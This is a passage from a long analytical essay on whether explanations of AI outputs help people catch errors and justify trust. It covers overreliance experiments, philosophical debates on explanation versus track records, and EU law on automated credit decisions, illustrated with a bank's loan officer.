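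On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those errors unaided, which may have taught them to be sceptical.

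The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in doubtful cases, but their decisions were no more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw such two-sided highlights chosen by a human expert called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Choosing a design by satisfaction survey would therefore have led to the wrong one.

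### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account that makes sense of many of these results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. In a simple version, let q be the officer's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, g what she gains by catching an error, and c what a check costs her. She checks if

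q × g > c

Suppose she thinks 10% of recommendations are wrong, and catching an error saves her an hour of work later. A check then saves her six minutes of later work on average. She accepts the recommendation if checking it means spending 15 minutes on the whole file, but she checks if the explanation names a missed payment in March that she can look up in three minutes.

An explanation can also lower her estimate of q. If its fluency persuades her that only 4% of recommendations are wrong, a check is worth only 2.4 minutes to her, so she skips even the three-minute one. So an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes errors easier to find, but can increase it if people take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

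Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which take a long time to solve, but not in small or medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, so their account predicted the direction of the effect better than the maze size at which it would start.

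Further experiments varied how hard the AI's advice was to check and how much people earned for solving a maze. A written list of moves ("left, left, up") contained the same information as the highlighted path but was tedious to follow, and it did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

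These mazes favor explanations because a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. A language model can write a smooth and consistent argument for a false answer, as most of the explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues show. The maze studies also reveal little about whether explanations make an AI seem competent, since the researchers had removed features known to increase trust. Other experiments provide evidence for that effect. For example, the hiring managers could see the personality rating without extra effort, yet the AI's reasoning still drew them away from it.

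The account also suggests why longer exposure might not solve the problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people have limited time and attention, so they may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands too much of either. Regardless of her training, an officer who must close 60 files by Friday has a high c.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

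*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner (Hedges' g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Working together improved on the better partner's results when people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better.

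Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't measure how well the AI did alone.

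The newer analysis also found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations help people find errors, because it comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways that explain the result. The researchers call the finding exploratory. It also concerns improvement over people working alone, which people can achieve by deferring to a model that performs better than they do.

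Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In experiments where they handled different parts of the task, the combination came closer to outperforming either one alone, or did so. A bank might have its model estimate the risk of default while the loan officer verifies documents and interviews applicants. This comparison is also exploratory, but it fits the hiring experiment, where people's input was most valuable when it provided information the AI lacked.

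### Confidence scores, sources and track records

A bank could instead show the model's confidence in each answer. This helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues had to correct the model's confidence scores before using them. Their participants did well with those scores, but no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the experiment could not measure how much the scores helped.

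Cohen and colleagues made that comparison using visual puzzles and LSAT questions. On the puzzles, people who saw a probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, more than any other group, but the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. On the LSAT questions, probabilities did not help: people got 47.0% right with them and 48.5% without. A probability can warn readers that an answer is doubtful without showing them what is wrong with it.

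Having language models express uncertainty also has mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which statements of uncertainty reduced overreliance and highlighting by confidence helped people catch errors. In another experiment it describes, marking uncertain words or withholding a direct answer reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues report an earlier study in which forcing people to think before they saw an explanation reduced their reliance on both wrong and right advice.

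Sources did better in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where they lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. Sources give people something to check. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked on a source were right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people clicked. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly.

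A performance record shows how often the system has been right. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that this information can increase reliance, which is useful if the system is good. But while an officer can use an overall figure to judge how much to rely on a model in general, it doesn't show in which cases to rely on it. Cohen and colleagues told the puzzle-solvers, who still got only half the puzzles right after seeing the AI's answers, that it had been right about 76% of the time. Separate records for different kinds of case should be more useful. A table showing poor results for patients over 80 would probably have revealed the pneumonia model's bias more clearly than a heatmap of bone.

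Software can also decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its highest probability was well above the second highest, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people decided every case. The calculation used existing answers, so the method still needs a trial.

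### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

In most of these experiments, members of the public solved problems for small payments, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Experts may find errors more easily, but the study of biased models suggests that expertise alone does not protect them from being misled.

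Studies of professionals also have weaknesses. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the gain from heatmaps was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so they may have judged the advice better or simply followed it more often.

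Many of the laboratory experiments have the opposite problem, because the AI was wrong in 40% or 50% of cases. When errors are that common, people who look for them soon find some. An officer whose model is wrong in one file out of fifty has much less reason to keep looking, and may be less alert when an error comes.

A bank can test its staff more realistically by planting errors in old files, such as an income with an extra zero, and mixing those files into the normal workload. It could then compare officers who see explanations with officers who don't, to learn whether the explanations help them catch the errors. The bank would also have to count how often officers overrule the model on the untouched files, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

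## Can explanation alone justify trust?

A bank that tests its officers with planted errors builds up a record of how often they and the model are right. Some philosophers think that a good enough record justifies relying on a model even if nobody can explain its outputs. Others think that anyone who acts on an output should know why the model produced it. They have argued mostly about medicine, but a loan officer faces the same choice.

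In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) describes two positions on when a clinician is justified in using a black-box output. On the Explanation View, she needs a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the model produced the output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. The Explanation View makes explanation necessary but not sufficient. Few philosophers claim that explanation alone is enough, but a company relies on that claim whenever it offers an explanation as the reason to trust its product.

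### The case for requiring an explanation

A model's track record doesn't show whether a particular decision is right. If a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants, the loan officer knows that roughly one recommendation in twenty is wrong, but not which one. An explanation gives her something to check. If the model recommended refusing an applicant because of a missed payment in March, she can check that month's records and may find that the bank's own payment system was down.

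The applicant needs a reason even more, because she can dispute a specific one, for example by producing a receipt for a payment recorded as missed. She has no such way to dispute the statement that the model is usually right, which can be true even if the model is wrong about her.

Holm's main argument is that a doctor should understand the evidence she uses, because she has to combine a model's output with everything else she knows about the patient and then answer for the result. Holm takes an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. If the woman asks why that would be better than a smaller operation, her doctor can list the side effects and report that the system is very accurate, but can't answer the question. Holm argues that the ideal of shared decision-making,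 in which doctor and patient deliberate using the same information, requires explanation. Where the ideal doesn't apply, Holm accepts that a system's tested accuracy may be enough.

The woman deserves an answer, but an explanation of the model might not provide it, because she is asking about the operations. Attribution scores would show her only what affected the ranking. Survival figures for similar patients after each operation would help her, and her doctor might find those in clinical trials without knowing how the system produced its ranking.

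Holm also responds to doubts about the explanations themselves. A heat map shows which area of a scan mattered to the output, but not what about that area mattered, and a clinician will tend to assume it was whatever she finds important. Holm suggests adding text that names the feature. Holm answers the complaint that post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful by pointing out that the ideal gas law also simplifies its subject and still explains how gases behave. But physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the law stops working, and Holm accepts that explanation methods have yet to reach the standard of such tested models. For now, the Explanation View requires explanations that nobody can reliably give for a black box, although a scorecard would easily satisfy the reasoning behind the view.

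### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies moods. The philosopher Alex John London drew on such cases in 2019 to argue against putting explainability before accuracy in medical AI. As Holm summarises the argument, randomised trials justify using a drug even if its mechanism remains unknown after decades of research, so equally good tests should justify using an opaque model. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes London as saying that people who want to secure trust should care how accurate a system is compared with the viable alternatives.

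This is a strong argument against the view that we may never act on what we can't explain, but it gives less support to the way developers usually test models. A drug trial compares outcomes for patients who get the drug with outcomes for those who don't. Developers often just compare a model's outputs with old records, and a model that passes may still not improve anyone's treatment. A drug's molecule also stays the same from one hospital to another, whereas a model's output depends on how each hospital records its data, as with the two hospitals that counted emergency visits differently.

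### Computational reliabilism

Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing that a barn is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this theory reliabilism. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted it to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and called their version computational reliabilism.

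Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation. A lucky run of good results would not count, because the theory requires that

Pr(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > Pr(next results are trustworthy, given that earlier ones were right by luck)

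The staff therefore need grounds for expecting the successes to continue. Durán and Jongsma take over four "reliability indicators" that can supply them:

- Verification compares the program's results with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or only one of its simplifying assumptions.
- A history of successful and failed implementations shows which methods of design and coding have worked before.
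- Expert knowledge covers the judgements of specialists who evaluate the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against transparency. If a second program, P, gives a readable account of the black box, A, a doctor who accepts the account needs a reason to think it is right about A. If P is opaque too, someone has to explain P, and the same problem arises again. The argument works against an elaborate explanation method whose pictures people accept because they look convincing. It is weaker against a short list of rules, because anyone can read them and count how often they agree with A. It doesn't apply to a scorecard, which needs no P. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but that assumes the black box predicts better than an interpretable model, and for tabular data it often doesn't.

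They would still add transparency to the indicators, and at one point they call it necessary for establishing reliability, although they write in their abstract that more transparency is not always necessary. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, find this confusing and think a reliabilist should say transparency is not necessary. That seems right, because a process can be reliable even if no one can see inside it.

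### Which indicators, and reliable for whom?

The journal published several commentaries on the article. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) identify the commentaries' shared concerns, including the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, whether it is enough to deliver trust, and what physicians remain responsible for. They attribute some of the resistance to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". That may be true of some critics, but the theory did have gaps.

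One gap was that Durán and Formanek had chosen their indicators for simulations. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) revises the list for machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types. Technical indicators include low error rates and careful handling of data. Scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm properly uses a field's concepts and theories. Social indicators include replication, testing and debate by other experts.

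Durán shows why technical performance is not enough, using a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.954, which means that, given one photograph from each group, the network ranked them correctly 95.4% of the time. Durán misreads this score as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this difference doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network didn't account for.

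Durán's conclusion is right, but an explanation could have exposed the problem too. One of the facial traits was the curvature of the mouth, which a smile changes. He concedes in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could reply along these lines.

The scientific indicators also make it less clear that Durán's theory is "external", as he calls it, meaning that it doesn't depend on showing an algorithm's inner workings. To know whether a program uses a concept properly, someone has to find out how the program represents it. Durán's own example is BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. He considers it more reliable than a system that merely analyses data, partly because it contains a graph of known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, but that graph is part of its inner workings. He also leaves open how to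 weigh conflicting indicators, so two hospitals could examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

A model that is reliable in one setting may also be unreliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians. Neither the mismatch nor the American record could establish whether Watson's recommendations or the clinicians' judgements were right. Within one bank, a model's good overall record can similarly hide poor results for a smaller group. A self-employed applicant has little reason to accept a model's decision just because the model works well for employees.

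Durán and Jongsma themselves argue that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors are already responsible for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how the scanners work.

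Belief and action are less separate than this suggests. Before anyone can believe the sepsis algorithm is reliable, someone has to make a value judgment about how many missed infections and how many needless courses of antibiotics are acceptable.

### Trust in the reasoning and trust in the record

In 2021 Alon Jacovi and colleagues described two ways in which a person can come to trust an AI system. They call trust intrinsic when she sees that the model's reasoning matches her own idea of good reasons, and extrinsic when she relies on an evaluation of the system's behaviour, such as a test or a track record. Ferrario and Loi note that extrinsic trust corresponds to the reliabilist's idea.

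Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by making a system worse and checking whether people's trust falls. Intrinsic trust can easily fail the test, because users may like a model's reasons even when its answer is wrong. The participants who rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally well had no warranted trust in this sense. Extrinsic trust can fail too, if the test cases were too easy or the company chose which results to publish.

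Ferrario and Loi ask when explanations add to justified trust. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. A doctor who has stopped checking every output of a system trusts it, and her trust is justified if she stopped because she knows its error patterns well, but not if she stopped because the interface looks professional. On this definition, explainability fosters justified trust only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor the system less.

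They argue that for the system's direct user it normally does neither. Tests measure how reliable a system is, and an explanation adds nothing to the result. Explanations may help developers find bugs, but developers still need new tests to show that the repaired system is better. A doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is monitoring the system, which by their definition is the opposite of trusting it.

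The patient is in a different position, because she has to trust the doctor and the system together, a pair that Ferrario and Loi call the "AI-user dyad". They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a system more accurate than he is. A heat map shows that the system's output depended on pixels far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation may have made the pair more reliable without making the system itself more reliable. Ferrario and Loi reasonably conclude that the public can trust medical AI only if it can trust some doctors not to trust the AI fully.

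Experiments on whether explanations have this effect in practice have had mixed results so far. Ferrario and Loi suggest that patients can treat explainability as a stand-in for the pair's reliability, since hospitals rarely have test data on pairs. But explainability is a poor stand-in if doctors with heat maps miss nearly as many errors as doctors without them.

A record for the pair would be better. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose counting past cases of complementarity as one indicator that a human-AI team is reliable. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if

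L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

where L is the average error. An officer who is wrong in 20% of cases and a model that is wrong in 16% achieve it if they are wrong in only 14% together. They would also achieve it with error rates of 45%, 44% and 43%, which is why Ferrario and colleagues want other indicators beside it. The average can hide a group for whom the team does worse, and the measure ignores the time the officer spends. It also depends on knowing the true outcomes, and researchers understand little about how well it holds up when the data or the system changes. Many teams would have no such record to show, since people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

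### When explaining takes too long

All these arguments assume that an explanation is available if someone wants it. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that an explanation can fail even when two honest, motivated parties already share some knowledge and can communicate perfectly.

They model the explainer's knowledge as a network of N concepts, K of which the listener also knows. To explain a new concept, the explainer tries the others one at a time until one turns out to be familiar to the listener, and builds a bridge from there. In the easiest case, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

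N / (K + 1)

An explainer who knows 300 concepts and shares nine of them with the listener needs 30 attempts on average. If they share 29, the average is ten. For a given overlap, an explainer who knows more concepts takes longer, because there are more to try.

The two don't know how much they share, and each failure makes a large overlap look less likely. If they start out considering every size of overlap equally likely, the first attempt has a 1/2 chance of success. If the attempts keep failing, the chance falls to 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third and 1/5 for the fourth. (The paper's formula for the second attempt contains an algebraic slip, but it also gives a lower value than for the first.) If the explanation would be worth an hour of their time, the third attempt is worth 15 minutes and the fourth 12. If each attempt takes 14 minutes, they should give up after three, although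 the fifth might have worked.

At that point the listener has to reject the output or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute, because someone who accepts a claim without connecting it to what she knows can't adapt it to a new case. They also worry that people will trust language models because of fluent but spurious explanations. They advise building verifiable track records in particular fields, a position close to that of the reliabilists.

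"Inevitable" is too strong for this result. The model shows that it can be rational to stop explaining, but someone who has no good evidence about a system can still refuse to use it. The model also treats explanation as teaching an unfamiliar concept, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused her may need only one fact she can already understand, such as that she missed a payment.

### A clear rule that predicts badly

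Suppose a bank uses a scorecard that adds points for a short time at the applicant's address and for not having a landline. Anyone can check the sum, and the bank gives every applicant a complete and faithful explanation. The bank then tests the scorecard on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted. It would have refused 200 of them, of whom 20 defaulted, and accepted 800, of whom 80 defaulted. The default rate is 10% in both groups, so the scorecard did no better than choosing borrowers at random.

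Nobody is justified in relying on this scorecard, even with its explanation, so explanation alone is not enough to justify trust. The explanation is still useful, because it lets applicants see how little the bank knows about them, and someone might object to the landline question. But time at an address sounds like a sensible criterion, so a loan officer could develop intrinsic trust in the rule, and only the outcomes would show her that it doesn't work. An explanation can more easily give people a good reason to distrust a model than justify trusting it.

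### An opaque model with a good record

Suppose another bank has used a black-box model for ten years. About 12% of the borrowers the model rated at a 12% risk defaulted, and its estimates matched the default rates at other levels of risk too. Outside auditors check the figures every year, separately for employees, self-employed people and other groups. The bank also lends to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, so the record covers them too.

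An officer at this bank is justified in believing an estimate of 12% as long as conditions stay much the same. Belief in a prediction can therefore be justified without an explanation. London and the reliabilists seem right about this, and even Holm would accept it outside shared decisions.

The applicant is in a weaker position than she would be at a bank that uses a good scorecard. She can ask to see the facts in her file, and if one is wrong, the bank can correct it and run the model again. If the facts are right but she thinks the model gives one of them too much weight, the bank can only cite the model's record for people like her. That record may justify the bank's estimate without giving her a fair chance to contest the decision.

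Hatherley would add that even the officer relies on the model without trusting it, just as a burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday without trusting her. Hatherley concludes, with Metzinger, that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because a model has no motives and can't bear responsibility for a mistake. If the definition of trustworthiness includes the people who run a system, they have to supply the motives and responsibility that the model lacks. The applicant needs someone at the bank who will admit a mistake and correct it, and neither the model's record nor an explanation of its output can guarantee that.

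A good record may not rule out rare disasters. If auditors examine 10,000 independent cases and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 2020 that a single egregious error can be enough reason to stop considering an algorithm reliable, for example if a face-recognition system identifies the wrong person as a criminal suspect.

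Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that it depends on the cause. A random fault may be bad luck, so he proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test makes sense for a computer glitch but is less helpful for a language model, whose answers vary from run to run. If a dangerous answer appears in 1% of runs, a second run will miss it 99% of the time, even though the fault is in the model.

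### When conditions change

For systematic errors, Durán asks what was wrong with the reliability indicators. A face-recognition system may have an excellent record until people start wearing masks in a pandemic. He says we should then suspend our judgement that the system is reliable instead of withdrawing it for good, much as we stop relying on our eyes to identify a barn in fog. We can judge the system reliable again when people stop wearing masks, or when developers have built and tested a version that works on masked faces.

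This is good advice for masks, which everyone can see, but changes in lending are harder to notice. If a loan takes a year to show whether the borrower will repay, the effect of a January rise in interest rates may not appear in the bank's records until the following January, and until then the model will look as accurate as before. The bank can watch for unusual applicants in the meantime, but that won't help if the same kinds of people apply and are now less likely to repay.

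Knowing what the model depends on would help an officer predict when it will be wrong. Suppose it gives a low risk to people who have worked for the same firm for ten years, and the town's largest employer announces that it will close. An officer who knows this about the model can predict that it will underestimate the risk for that employer's long-serving workers before any of them has missed a payment, which she could not predict from ten years of good results alone.

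Another example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits that the software allowed for it, and the rocket broke up. The software's record on Ariane 4 was no help in predicting this. Because it was ordinary code that engineers could read, they could have predicted the failure by comparing the 16-bit limit with the planned flight path, but nobody checked.

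Using a model can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán discusses a well-known model of pneumonia patients, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that gave people with asthma a low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care those patients had received. If a hospital used it to send them home, they would lose the care that had kept their risk low. A test on old records would confirm the prediction, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the estimate would probably object at once.

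Explanations can also reveal an individual case that the designers never considered. Durán describes a patient named Kathryn. NarxCare, an American system that scores people's risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged her because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. He recommends that doctors check the patient's history in critical cases like this and that the wider community debate the system's outputs. A list of the prescriptions behind Kathryn's score would have made the doctor's check much quicker.

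Explanation still doesn't replace the lost record. After the first unexpected defaults, attribution scores may help the bank find what changed, though they can't reveal a cause missing from the model's inputs. The bank must also test the repaired model on new borrowers before its officers can rely on it again. Until then, it could send the affected applications to people who know about the change, and lend less based on the old estimates.

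## What explanations does the law require?

A bank can choose how far to rely on a model, but the law often specifies what it must tell the people it refuses. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the personal-data law that has applied since May 2018. Consumer-credit law adds a duty for lenders, and the AI Act will add another. The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

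### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One of the recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law but create no duties themselves.

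A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 lets people ask a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, what data it holds about them. If the controller has made an Article 22 decision, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the intended consequences for the person. It normally has a month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give the same information about the logic without waiting for a request.

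None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in the recital. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR lets people learn how a system works in general, but not why it made a particular decision about them. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. The Court of Justice of the EU later took much the same view.

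### Who decides when a bank buys a score?

Article 22 covers only decisions made without real human involvement, so a company can try to avoid it by pointing to a human somewhere in the process. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

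The Court rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating someone's probability of repaying is itself an automated decision by the agency if a lender "draws strongly" on that figure in deciding whether to offer a contract. Without this ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the lender would not have known how the agency reached the figure.

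A human reviewer can also be too passive to count as meaningful human intervention. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four Uber drivers who challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, a Dutch court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A loan officer who has no time to open the file, or no permission to overrule the model, would probably not count either.

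If an officer properly reviews the file, the decision falls outside Article 22. The applicant gets a better procedure but loses her clearest right to an explanation of the model's part in the decision. Article 15 requires information about the logic involved "at least" for Article 22 decisions, so she could argue that the requirement also covers hers, but the bank could dispute that.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

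The fullest account of what a company must explain comes from a court case about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer named in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

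An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court appointed an expert to work out what the agency still had to tell her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

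In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it gave for her. However complex the calculation, the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

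The Court suggested that a national court could find it enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also presents this as optional. The suggestion is sensible because a company can get the answer by rerunning the model with different data, whereas attribution scores generally do not provide it.

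The words "actually applied" also matter for black-box models, because an unfaithful explanation method may give an applicant reasons that played no part in her refusal. The Court did not discuss explanation methods. A bank that uses a scorecard has an easier task, because the Court objected to complex formulas as explanations, and a sum of three numbers is probably intelligible without further explanation.

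CK had also been told one result while the phone company apparently acted on another. The Court held that, if the national court confirmed this, the agency would have to explain the difference. This would explain a deviation, but only between two outputs of the same agency. Nobody had to explain why either result differed from CK's real ability to pay €10 a month.

### When the company pleads a trade secret

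Dun & Bradstreet had argued from the start that its method was a trade secret. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

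The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means CK may never be able to check the explanation herself. The Austrian court had worried that a company could provide false information. Under the Court's answer, a false explanation breaks the law because it does not describe the procedure actually applied, but it may take an official with access to the secret material to discover that the explanation is false.

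It can also take a long time. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, which the national court still had to apply.

### A pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's amendments to the AI Act are now law, but its amendments to the GDPR are not, so Article 22 had not changed by December 2026.

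The member states agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament was due to agree its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). As of 23 November, the final negotiations had not begun, and an adviser in the Parliament expected it to miss the February date (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026).

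Under the proposal, the exception for contracts would let a company automate a decision even if a human could have made it. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a company's claim that it needed to automate. The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automation is allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to it. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, noted with approval that the member states' first draft seemed to have dropped this change. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026), from May, still let a company automate where a human could decide, but required it to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods.

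These changes would make it easier for a bank to automate its refusals, but the bank would still have to explain them. The proposed limits on access requests could do more damage. Turki reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to four past disputes about workers' data. In one, six Uber drivers had used their right of access to find out how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this information. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could object to such a request on the grounds that the drivers wanted evidence for a labour dispute rather than protection of their data.

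A bank could raise the same objection against an applicant who asks for an explanation because she is thinking of suing it. The Council's draft from May would require the company to show that the person had an abusive intention, for example because she offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. That would protect a genuine applicant better, but the draft also counted an intention to harm court proceedings as abuse, and a bank might interpret that phrase too broadly.

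### What providers must tell deployers

A bank that buys its model may know little about it, which limits what the bank can explain. To address this, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs.

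Two items in the instructions directly concern explanation. Where appropriate, the provider must describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. It must also describe the technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly oblige a provider to build such features if the system has none.

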